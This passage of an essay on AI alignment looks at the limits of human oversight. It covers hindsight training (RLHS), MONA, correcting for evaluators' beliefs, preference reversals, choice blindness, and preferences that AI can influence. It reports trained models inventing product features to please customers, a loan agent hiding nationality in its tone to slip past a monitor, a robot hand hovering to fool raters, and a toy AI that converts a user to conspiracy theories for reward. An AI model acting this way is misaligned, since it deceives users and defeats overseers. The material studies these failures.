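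I think this reply is formally correct, but the two cases differ in how the AI could improve its estimate. A more capable AI could presumably get from 70% to near certainty about the diamond by weighing or scanning the boxes. It isn't clear what would do the same for the boatyard. The AI might know every fact about both plans and still predict the official's reflective verdict no better than chance, and some value questions may have no answer to predict. Christiano wanted to judge actions so that we wouldn't have to settle what we value, but we still have to when the choice between two actions depends on it. The official could postpone the question by approving a plan that leaves the boatyard's site free for now, if the AI has drawn one up.

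### Judging after the outcome

If people are bad at foreseeing consequences, developers could ask for their ratings after the consequences have played out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed a training method based on this idea in *RLHS*. They argue that when people rate a conversation with an AI assistant, they are partly rating the outcome they expect from it, and the assistant's words shape that expectation. Training on these ratings therefore rewards the assistant for raising people's expectations.

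They express this with two definitions. Let s be the state of the world just after the conversation, z the person's state of mind at that point, and θ her preferences. EU(s, z; θ) is the utility she can expect from then on, given how she will act. Then:

foresight value = the average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from the person's beliefs

hindsight value = the average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from the AI's world model

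The world model is the AI's own picture of how things are and what will happen next. The definitions differ only in whose beliefs about the world go into the average. The person's beliefs depend on what the assistant told her, but the world model doesn't have to, because developers can leave the conversation out of its input. Even if the world model is inaccurate, the assistant gains nothing by distorting it. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the world model simulates what happens after the person acts on the assistant's advice, and the evaluator sees the simulated outcome before giving a rating.

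Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly on a shopping adviser. A customer chooses among three products, such as televisions, and has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. The adviser can see a table of the products' features. The customer can't, and has to ask. A larger language model played the customers and also served as the world model. They scored each purchase by its "true utility":

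- buying nothing scores 0
- buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1
- buying a product that has it scores the lowest price among the suitable products, divided by the price the customer paid

So if the cheapest 8K television costs $1,438 and the customer buys another 8K model for $1,860, the score is about 0.77.

Training a small language model on immediate ratings made simulated customers very satisfied but led them to buy badly. On scales from −1 to 1, their satisfaction reached 0.97 while their true utility fell to −0.71. The model had learned to claim that products had features they lacked, or that the table didn't mention. Training with simulated hindsight instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised true utility to 0.18. True utility still reached 0.12 when the small model served as its own, less accurate, world model.

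Two hundred people recruited online then took part in a study with ten shopping scenarios. Each scenario had 20 participants, half of whom dealt with an adviser trained on immediate ratings and half with one trained on hindsight. Participants asked about the required feature or the price, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. All participants rated their satisfaction again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret rate is how often buyers returned it.

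| Adviser trained on | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The two groups were almost equally satisfied when they made their decisions, so anyone who looked only at initial satisfaction would conclude that the advisers were equally good. For the adviser trained on immediate ratings, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's initial satisfaction and how well they actually did.

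These participants lacked information and the adviser misled them. Perfect oversight rules out both, so the study measures ordinary oversight. A customer who could see the adviser's table would have known which televisions had 8K resolution, and hindsight would have had little to correct. The study also told participants to get 8K resolution, so they could find out that a television lacked it, but not that they had never cared about it, which is the discovery that matters for an overseer who already has all the facts.

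It follows from the definitions that the method would add little under perfect oversight. If the overseer knows everything the AI knows, her beliefs about the world match the world model, and the two averages are the same. Any remaining gap must come from an assumption in the definitions, such as that she can work out the average correctly or tell how much she will like the result. Simulated hindsight might help a little with that, because a vivid description can make an outcome feel more real to her, but she would still be reading about the promenade rather than living next to it.

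Liang and colleagues also prove that the error between hindsight feedback and ideal feedback shrinks exponentially as the hindsight feedback accounts for consequences further ahead. The proof holds the person's preferences θ fixed, so it applies to an evaluator who doesn't look far enough ahead, but not to one whose standards change.

One reported failure of the method would matter even to a well-informed official. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two had them, at $950 and $770, but the adviser trained on hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. The racks were adjustable, so the customer found nothing wrong in hindsight and never saw what would have happened with the cheaper machine. Similarly, the official will see how the promenade turned out, but not how the working river she turned down would have.

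### Judging before the outcome

Farquhar and colleagues want the verdict before any results are in, which is why MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", leaves a step's later results out of its reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that maximizes its immediate reward plus all the later rewards it can expect. In MONA, the agent maximizes

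r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward for the step and r_A is the overseer's own estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent still acts with the future in mind, but all of the foresight comes from the overseer.

The reason to ignore outcomes is that an agent can influence how good they look. Farquhar and colleagues are most worried about multi-step reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy in which at least two steps work only in combination. In one of their experiments, a language model reviewed loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version alone. A second language model monitored the rewriting and penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct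 decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that scored almost perfectly and hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, making a Welsh applicant's finances sound fine and an English applicant's identical finances sound doubtful. Changing only the nationality on the applications made the agent's performance collapse. The agent trained with MONA scored about as well as one can without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

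They then made approval depend on outcomes again. A fixed copy of a model made the loan decision from each summary, and the result of that decision became the summary's approval. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through tone again, and the fixed model responded to it. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan *seems* good to the overseer, not on what it leads to.

The monitor in this experiment read every word of the summaries but didn't know what their tone conveyed. The agent was using knowledge that the monitor lacked, so this isn't a case of perfect oversight either.

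Farquhar and colleagues reply to RLHS. RLHS addresses flattery, a one-step problem that they accept MONA can't prevent. But they think that feedback based on outcomes invites hacking over several steps, and that for future superhuman systems it would be safer to rely on foresight and deal with flattery in other ways. The experiments show that each method can prevent a particular failure, but they don't settle which is better, because neither group tested the other's method in its own setting.

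An overseer who judges actions in advance can reject good ones. Move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016 looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer rating moves in advance would have rated it poorly, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never learn to play it. For this reason, the researchers don't recommend the method for today's systems, where they think people can still detect and correct most hacking. In their post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add that MONA isn't guaranteed to prevent even hacking over several steps, because each step on the path to a disaster might look best to the overseer.

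An overseer can also mix the two approaches, and Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options. At the cautious end, she approves a step only if it would help her finish the task herself. She could instead predict how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, or pay better forecasters to predict it, perhaps through a prediction market. Beyond that, she could look at simulated outcomes, and finally at real ones. Farquhar and colleagues expect rewards to rise and safety to fall as outcomes play a larger part. Even with a prediction market, traders in the loan task might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, without mentioning that nobody wanted the agent to get it that way.

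Perfect oversight would remove most of the original reason for both methods. The customer would know the television's resolution and the monitor would understand the tone, so there would be no false hopes to correct and no hidden strategy to guard against. But the official could still err whether she judged before or after seeing the result. If she judges beforehand, her approval reflects her mistakes about the risks and about how she will feel. If she judges afterwards, she knows what the promenade is like to live with, but she has seen only one outcome, which may have been lucky.

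The riskier barrier shows how badly luck can mislead her. Suppose she rates results from 1 to 5, and gives a barrier that works a 5, a raised road a 4 and a flooded hospital a 1. The barrier with the £800 million risk would then average

0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.96

which beats the road, because a five-point scale has no room for how bad the disaster would be. Collecting more ratings of this kind wouldn't help. A later verdict also comes too late for this riverside, since the quay is already there, although it might improve the plans for the next one.

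### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

Another option is to keep the overseer's verdict but interpret it better. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from a well-known failure. Human evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only hovered in front of the ball, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle, and the evaluators approved. Training on that approval teaches the robot to hover. But if the developers knew the evaluators believed they had seen a grasp, they could count the approval in favour of grasping, and it would be good evidence of what the evaluators wanted.

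In their model, a person gives a weight to each feature she cares about in what an AI does. The true value of a plan is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. She rates the plan using the same weights, but applies them to the features she *believes* it has.

Suppose the official cares about a dry road and an open waterfront, each scored from 0 to 1. Plan P scores 1 for the waterfront but, because of the quay, only 0.2 for the road. She thinks its road score is 1 and rates the plan 8. Plan Q scores 1 for the waterfront and 0 for the road. She knows this and rates it 3.

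| | Flood protection she believes in | Actual flood protection | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan P | 1 | 0.2 | 8 |
| Plan Q | 0 | 0 | 3 |

An AI that knows what the overseer believes can infer that she values the waterfront at 3 and a dry road at 5. Plan P offers only 0.2 of full protection, so by her own values it is worth 0.2 × 5 + 3 = 4. An AI that assumes she saw plan P correctly will attribute the 5 points she gave it beyond the waterfront's 3 to that 0.2 of protection. It will conclude that she values a fully dry road at 5 / 0.2 = 25, and it might sacrifice nearly everything else on the riverside to get one.

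Lang and Forré list three reasons why developers can't just ask people for the true value of what an AI has done. First, people may not see everything the AI did. Second, they may see all of it but be unable to tell which features it has, as when someone reads every line of a mathematical proof and can't tell whether it is correct. Third, they may not know how much weight they give each feature well enough to give a number. Perfect oversight solves the first problem. It solves the second only where the AI can tell which features are present, and it doesn't solve the third.

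Even with a correct model of the official's beliefs, her ratings may not be enough to determine her values. If every plan she saw had both a dry road and an open waterfront, her ratings would show how much she values the two together but not how much she values each. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if her beliefs about the things she rates vary enough to cover every combination of features that could really occur.

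The main limitation is that developers must already know which features the person cares about, the extent to which each possible behaviour has them, and what she believes about everything she rates. The model also assumes that value is a weighted sum of these features. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has even an explicit list of the features people use. They therefore look for models that are flexible enough to represent whatever the true model of a person's beliefs could, but need not match it exactly, and suggest building these from large pretrained AI models. The proposal is preliminary, and the work is theoretical.

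The difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann raised about planners and reward functions also applies here. The official's ratings of 8 and 3 fit a person who wants a dry road moderately and misjudges the quay, but they fit equally well a person who understands the quay and wants a dry road five times as much. This is a particular problem for perfect oversight. If the official knows that plan P offers only 0.2 of protection but slips into treating it as full protection when she rates it, an AI that assumes she is perfectly informed will choose the second reading and treat her remaining misjudgments as things she wants.

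## Preferences that shift with the question and over time

Lang and Forré's correction for mistaken beliefs assumes that an overseer gives each feature of a plan the same weight every time she rates one, but people often don't. The official might pick one plan when asked to choose between two, then favour the other when asked to score them on the same afternoon. Or she might answer the same way however she is asked, but prefer the working river at forty and the promenade at fifty-five because she has come to care about different things. Better questions could help in the first case but not the second, since her answers at each age are already sincere and consistent.

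### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bets and choices in gambling decisions*, asked 261 male undergraduates to choose between the two bets in each pair and later to price each bet separately. In each pair, one bet was more likely to win and the other paid more. Students who chose the bet that was more likely to win often put a higher price on the other one.

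A transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic records one student's answers about two such bets, with the stakes in points:

| | Chance of winning | Win | Loss | Average result | His three bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 11/36 | 1,600 | 150 | 385 | 500, 650, 550 |
| Bet B | 35/36 | 400 | 100 | 386 | 400, 400, 400 |

He chose B over A all three times, yet all his bids for A were higher than his bids for B. The averages are almost equal, so a person could reasonably prefer either bet, but his answers conflict. Suppose he would buy or sell a bet at the price he names. Someone could sell him A for 550 points, let him exchange it for B, which he prefers, and then buy B from him for 400. He would have no bet and 150 fewer points than he started with, and they could repeat the trades.

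Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversal to how people arrive at the two answers. Someone naming a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downwards for the bet's other features. Someone choosing between bets has no natural starting point, so the amount to win has less influence. They add that one need not call this irrational, although it casts doubt on expected utility as a description of how people decide. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they found that the reversals also occur outside student groups, among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average.

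These experiments come closer to perfect oversight than most. The gamblers knew the odds and the stakes, and the reversals don't depend on anyone misleading them. They may not have known each bet's average result, which takes some arithmetic to work out, but an AI would have supplied it.

The official could reverse her preferences in the same way. If she scores the plans one at a time, she might start from the number of new homes and take off a little for the flood risk. If she compares two plans side by side, she might give the flood risk more weight and pick the plan she scored lower. Developers who trained one AI on her scores and another on her choices would get systems that rank the two plans in opposite orders. Her values can agree with at most one of those rankings, so at least one form of her approval diverges from her values, whatever those values are. A sceptic who identifies her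 values with whatever she approves of would have to say which form of approval counts.

### The same facts in other words

Wording can have a similar effect. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Some respondents read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A. Others read that 400 people would die under programme C, while programme D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C, even though it has the same outcome as A.

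Each respondent saw only one description, though anyone could have worked out the other by subtracting from 600. Under perfect oversight, the official would see both. She would know that her two reactions conflict, but she couldn't decide from the facts alone which one to give up. Asking for a neutral description might not help, because there may not be one. An AI that picked the wording most likely to get her signature would be manipulating her, which perfect oversight rules out, but an honest AI also has to use some wording.

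### Defending a choice one did not make

Experiments on choice blindness suggest caution about relying on the official's stated reasons when her verdict depends on the wording. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they preferred, then secretly swapped the faces and asked them to explain their choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. In similar experiments on moral and political attitudes, participants noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

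Wu repeated the experiment with the task that RLHF raters do. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant compared two answers about why people call Lucifer the "morning star" and chose the one that mentioned an association with Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

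Wu deceived the participants, so the study breaks the assumption that nobody manipulates the overseer. Nor is 91% an error rate for real training data, since developers don't normally swap raters' answers behind their backs. The study is more informative about explanations. Asking overseers for their grounds looked like a promising way to separate the merits of a plan from extraneous reasons for signing it. But if people can sincerely explain a choice they didn't make, the official's explanation of a choice she did make may also be something she put together afterwards. An older experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, which Wu describes, points the same way. Shoppers comparing four identical pairs of stockings preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned its position. (They didn't know that the stockings were identical, so they lacked a fact that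 perfect oversight would have given them.)

Explanations still have some value. Some of Wu's participants didn't notice the swap but gave reasons that fit their original answer, so they seem to have remembered something of why they chose it.

### Is there a preference behind the answer?

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued from findings like these that people often don't have a preference ready when asked for one. They construct it while answering, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. An official who thinks of the flooded road when the question mentions winter, and of the boatyard when it mentions jobs, cares about both. But her answer is better evidence of which one she was thinking about than of how much each matters to her.

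Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF researchers have neglected this. Much work deals with how to combine people's ratings, and little with whether the ratings express preferences at all. They distinguish four types of response:

| Type | What lies behind the rating | Evidence about values | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task requires an answer | None | Exclude it or give it less weight |
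| Constructed preference | A preference the rater forms on the spot | Weak | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion, inattention or a faulty question | None | Fix the question or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | Strongest | Train on it |

To tell them apart, they propose checking whether a person's ratings are consistent. She should rate the same item similarly on different days and when the wording or the order of the options changes, and her ratings of related items should fit together. These checks can't detect when raters interpret a question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can still be perfectly consistent.

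They ran the check across time on PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' answers. They found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same answer differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The average difference was 35 points. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which they called a non-attitude. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They called this a constructed preference because such an answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

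The classification relies heavily on the judgement of Ghafouri and colleagues, who accept that it is interpretive. One of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content, so it isn't surprising that they classified all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. Other explanations are possible. For example, a rater who scores each answer relative to others she has just seen could also give the same greeting very different scores. Because the researchers studied only inconsistent ratings, their classification can't show how common non-attitudes are overall. It is also unclear how common inconsistency is in PRISM. The rate is 20% of similar pairs in the main results but 55% in a later check with the same similarity threshold, and the researchers don't reconcile the figures.

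To check whether ratings changed with wording, the researchers used PluriHarms, in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They compared seven pairs of similar prompts, rated by 100 people. The researchers judged the prompts in three pairs to be equivalent, but 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the other four pairs, they judged one prompt to be more harmful, but 7.9% of the responses rated the other prompt higher by more than 15 points. In the most extreme case, one person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

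However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. One reactor prompt asked how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asked how to maximize power while suppressing automatic shutdown. A rater might have taken the first for sabotage and the second for reckless engineering. The rater might also have known too little about reactors to see that both were dangerous. In that case, the inconsistency comes from ignorance that perfect oversight would remove.

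### What happens when developers remove inconsistent raters?

Ghafouri and colleagues' detailed results support a weaker claim than their headline result, which is that removing the least consistent raters changes the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by over 13 points out of 100.

For this analysis, they grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured each person's inconsistency on a theme as

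variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of equally many of her ratings picked at random

Suppose someone's ratings of five prompts about self-harm have a variance of 300, and random sets of five of her ratings have an average variance of 600. Her ratio is 0.5, which would count as a sign of a structured preference. But nobody has asked her the same question twice, so the ratio doesn't show whether she would give the same answer again. A rater who carefully separates the mild prompts in a theme from the severe ones can also look less consistent than one who rates them all at 90.

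The 13 points are the difference between the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the raters. If the halves are equal in size, the overall average is midway between theirs, so removing the less consistent half would move it by only about 6.6 points. The changed verdicts come from simulated panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of the more consistent raters reached a different majority verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of the less consistent raters did so on 11. The paper doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

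The more consistent raters tended to judge prompts more harmful. If inconsistency were random error around a shared view, the more consistent and less consistent halves would have similar average ratings, but they don't. This doesn't show that the stricter raters are right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the less consistent raters would improve a trained model.

### A choice made three times out of four

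One reply is that developers can use unstable answers as they are. If a rater picks answer A over answer B in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry formula can represent by scoring A about 1.1 points higher than B. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often right for constructed preferences, where different contexts bring different legitimate considerations to mind. But they object that the formula doesn't distinguish these from cases where the rater has no preference, or where her choices depend on the wording or the order of the options.

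Even for constructed preferences, the percentage depends on which contexts the developers include. Suppose the official always picks the boatyard plan when the question mentions jobs, and always picks the housing plan when it mentions the waiting list. If three-quarters of the questions mention jobs and the rest mention the waiting list, she will pick the boatyard 75% of the time and seem to prefer it weakly, even though she reacts strongly to both considerations. Reversing the proportions would make her seem to prefer the housing plan just as weakly. The 75% measures how much she prefers the boatyard only if the mix of questions reflects how much jobs and housing matter to her, which is what the developers were trying to find out.

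Errors on such close calls can do a lot of damage in training. Wu trained reward models on data in which some of the labels were reversed, so that the rejected answer counted as the preferred one. With 30% of the labels reversed, the reward signal nearly disappeared if the errors fell on the pairs that were hardest for the model to separate, but most of it survived if they fell on the easiest pairs. Developers might not notice a moderate amount of error, since reversing a random 10% of the labels lowered the model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer by only 0.9 percentage points.

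### One careful overseer

Unlike these raters, who scored many short items with little at stake, the official has one decision to make and as much time as the job allows. The most striking example, the reply to "Hello", meets the knowledge requirement of perfect oversight because there was nothing more to know about it, but hardly anyone has values that bear on it. Only four of the 44 inconsistent ratings in PRISM concerned ethical or political content, the kind closest to her situation. Ghafouri and colleagues classified three of those as constructed and one as genuine but unsettled. The result about majority verdicts doesn't apply to her, because she is the only judge.

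The study therefore can't show how often a careful, fully informed overseer would contradict herself, but it suggests how she could find out. She could score the plans on one day and choose between them on another, with different wording and in a different order. If her verdicts agree, her approval doesn't depend on those differences, though a bias that affects every version equally would go undetected. If they disagree, she can consider which one better reflects what she cares about. If she can't tell, developers shouldn't treat either verdict as her settled view.

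### When the person herself changes

These checks can mislead when a person's values have changed. If the official prefers the working river at forty and the promenade at fifty-five, repeating the question will make her look inconsistent, even if rewording it would not have changed her answer at either age. She may also have predicted the change correctly, unlike the students who guessed wrong about life in California. The question is then whether to go by her approval when she signs the plan or her approval later, when she is living with it.

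The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses extreme cases in *Transformative Experience* (2014). A transformative experience teaches a person something she could not have learned otherwise and changes what she cares about. Having a child can be like this. In Paul's more fanciful example, you have the chance to become a vampire, and your friends have all done it and recommend it. You can't imagine what it is like, and their recommendation comes from people who now have a vampire's preferences. So you can't decide in the usual way, by estimating how good each outcome would be for you. Paul suggests that you could instead decide based on whether you want to discover what your new life and preferences would be.

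Perfect oversight would be of limited help here. If an AI knew that 95% of new vampires are content, the overseer would know it too, but she would still have to decide how much weight to give a contentment she now finds repugnant. Few riverside plans would change anyone this much. A milder form of the problem is common, though, because people often grow attached to the places they live in.

A person's later approval can fail to settle which choice she should make, even though her later self has the experience. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Krister Bykvist considers a person who knows that if she marries, she will come to prefer being single, and if she stays single, she will come to prefer being married. Her later self will regret either choice. The same problem would arise if she were going to be glad of whichever choice she made.

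Richard Pettigrew's proposal in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) is to take a weighted average over a person's past, present and future selves. Suppose that the official now values the working river at 8 and the promenade at 5. If the town builds the promenade, she will come to value it at 9. If the town keeps the working river, she will go on valuing that at 8. With weight w on her later self and the rest on her present self, the promenade is worth

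5 × (1 − w) + 9 × w = 5 + 4w

and the river is worth 8 whatever w is. The promenade wins only if w is greater than 0.75. (The sum assumes that a point means the same to both selves, which is itself debatable.) An AI could predict every one of her future attitudes and still not know which plan to recommend, because no prediction supplies w.

### An AI that can change its judge

The choice of whose approval counts matters even more when the AI can influence who the later self will be. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this formally. Standard reinforcement learning uses one reward function to score every step, but in this model the score also depends on the person's cognitive state θ, meaning anything that affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, so the same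 person can score the same action differently at different times.

In one of their toy cases, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, he gives the AI a score of −100 for showing them. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives it 100. If the AI adds up the scores that Bob gives at each step, three steps of conspiracy theories earn it

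−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

If doing nothing earns 0, the AI does better by converting him, although the Bob it started with never wanted this.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which scores to count. Five of them show the range:

| Whose scores count | What the AI does to Bob |
|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | Converts him if it has at least three steps |
| Bob as he is at the end | Converts him even if it has only one step |
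| Bob as he is at the start | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
| Bob as he would have been without the AI | Leaves him alone |
| Every possible Bob, each of whom must find the result at least as good as doing nothing | Does nothing |

They compare ordinary RLHF to the rule that counts Bob's scores at the end, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when its flattery or persuasion may already have swayed them. The same concern applies to Liang and colleagues' training on hindsight, because judging at the end can reward the AI for changing the person's preferences.

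Counting only a person's initial preferences also causes problems. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that served his initial preferences would make him a poet and keep encouraging him to remain one, however unhappy he became. If the AI instead served the preferences he would have had without it, it would allow for his preferences changing, but it couldn't help him develop better ones than he would have formed alone.

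Most people will side with the Bob who hasn't seen any conspiracy theories. One reason is presumably that conspiracy theories tend to be false, and perfect oversight excludes an AI that misleads him. But Carroll and colleagues observe that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. For example, the AI might take Bob to the opera instead. He dreads the first evening but afterwards wants to keep going back. Nobody has lied to him, yet the earlier and later Bob disagree about whether the AI should have taken him. We can't tell from the numbers which Bob is right, because the numbers are the same in both stories.

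The last rule in the table avoids taking sides. It calls a policy π unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every possible θ

where EU_θ is the total score that the person in state θ would expect to give. Raising the riverside road might pass this test, if the official would want a dry road whatever else she came to care about. The promenade would fail if she would now rather leave the river as it is. So would the trip to the opera. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the rule often permits nothing but inaction, and conclude that designers must either accept this degree of caution or make a contestable judgement about which influence is acceptable.

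### Judging from a person's final preferences

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose to make that judgement openly. They think that AI systems inevitably influence what people want, so designers should limit the influence instead of trying to eliminate it. In their model, the AI tries to increase its estimate of a person's well-being, but only by means that satisfy several constraints. One of them is reflective endorsement:

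D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is the trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of actions, events and changes in the person up to a final time T. θ_T is her preferences at time T, D is her dissatisfaction with the trajectory at that time, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers allow. The trajectory is judged from the end because people often regret what pleased them at the time and are later glad of things that felt like a sacrifice.

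If this is the only constraint, the AI can meet it by changing the person. The AI influences both τ and θ_T, so it can either give the official a riverside she will endorse or change her so that she endorses the one she gets. Suppose ε is 2 and her dissatisfaction with the promenade would be 6 by her present standards. If the AI fills her news with cheerful stories about promenades for several years and lowers her dissatisfaction to 1, the plan passes. Bob's conversion would also pass, because Bob, now a conspiracy theorist, is content with how he became one.

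A constraint is still somewhat safer than a goal. An AI that tried to maximize final approval would keep changing the official as long as her approval rose. Under the constraint, the AI gains nothing by reducing her dissatisfaction below 2. But it still has an incentive to reduce her dissatisfaction to 2 if that would let it carry out a plan it expects to be better for her well-being.

Kanwal and Tran have other constraints that limit such changes. They require that the AI's influence should not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This would probably protect Bob from conspiracy theories, but not from opera, and it wouldn't protect the official from a long run of true stories about promenades. Another constraint, bounded influence, compares her with how she would have developed under some baseline, such as minimal intervention by the AI:

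Δ(t) = the distance between her expected preferences at time t with the AI and under the baseline

The sum of Δ(t) over all periods must not exceed a budget B, and no single Δ(t) may exceed a limit δ.

This limits how far the AI can change her, but the sum counts a change again in every period it lasts. Suppose there are ten yearly periods, B is 6 and δ is 3. If the AI shifts her preferences by 1 in the first year and they stay there, the sum is 10, which is over the budget. If it leaves her alone for nine years and shifts them by 3 in the tenth, the sum is only 3. The constraint therefore forbids the small early change and allows the large late one, just before the AI needs her endorsement. Kanwal and Tran present their formulas as a sketch, and mention that designers could require endorsement over a period instead of at one moment, which would make a last-minute change less useful.

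A limit on how much preferences can change also doesn't distinguish learning from manipulation, so a tight limit stops good teaching along with bad influence. Kanwal and Tran partly deal with this by letting the baseline vary. Designers of an educational system, for example, might use a human tutor. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Someone therefore has to decide which changes count as improvements before applying the limit, and that decision could be wrong.

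The designers could also require the earlier self's consent to the process. If the official agrees to spend a summer in a town with a promenade and comes home wanting one, her new approval seems more trustworthy than if the AI had arranged the same change without telling her. Carroll and colleagues suggest that it may help to include people's preferences about changes in their own preferences, which would allow for such a requirement. But requiring consent in advance is too strict as a general rule, because people are sometimes rightly grateful for changes they would have refused.

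Consent to a deliberate process also does not cover the plan's own influence on the official's preferences. The AI might never try to change her, but if the town builds the promenade, she will have walked along it for fifteen years by the time anyone asks her to look back. An AI that picks plans by predicted final approval will therefore tend to favour whatever people get used to most easily, even over a plan they would have liked better from the start but kept arguing about.

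## Overseers who are unsure what they value

An official may sign a plan that affects mudflats before she has worked out whether the herons there matter in their own right or only because residents like to look at them. She can be unsure about this even if her answer doesn't depend on how the question is worded and she expects her outlook to stay the same for years. Uncertainty about what matters, or how much, is called value uncertainty, and a person can have it even when she knows all the ordinary facts.

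*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes a woman called Alice who has £20. She could eat out or buy four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the nets would do, but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she doesn't know whether eating out would be wrong. In a second example, the members of a government know how much a carbon tax would cost people alive now and how much it would help people in the future, but not how to weigh one group against the other. More facts about the tax would make their estimates of these effects more accurate, but wouldn't necessarily settle how to weigh the two groups.

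Facts help when an overseer seems unsure about her values but is actually unsure about the facts. Sophie, another of their characters, is sure that she shouldn't eat a person but unsure whether a chicken counts as one. She can't tell whether this is because she knows too little about what chickens experience or because she doesn't know which traits make something a person. Perfect oversight would settle what chickens experience if the AI knew, but it might not settle which traits make something a person.

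Value uncertainty also differs from having no preference. The official can't decide between two serious considerations, while some people who rate a chatbot's greeting have no preference behind their answer.

### Two plans and two views

Suppose the official has a credence of 0.6 in the view that only residents count, meaning she thinks it 60% likely to be right, and a credence of 0.4 in the view that wildlife counts as well. Plan X puts a marina on the mudflats. Plan Y is more modest and leaves most of the mudflats alone. The scores below measure each plan's choiceworthiness, which is how strong the reasons for choosing it are according to a given view.

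| | Residents only (0.6) | Residents and wildlife (0.4) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Plan Y | 6 | 5 | 5.6 |

The last column weights each score by her credence in the view:

X: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Y: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.6

Choosing the plan with the highest result is called maximizing expected choiceworthiness. MacAskill and colleagues defend this rule when the scores of different views are on the same scale. Under this rule she approves plan Y, and she would approve X only if she were more than 86% confident in the first view.

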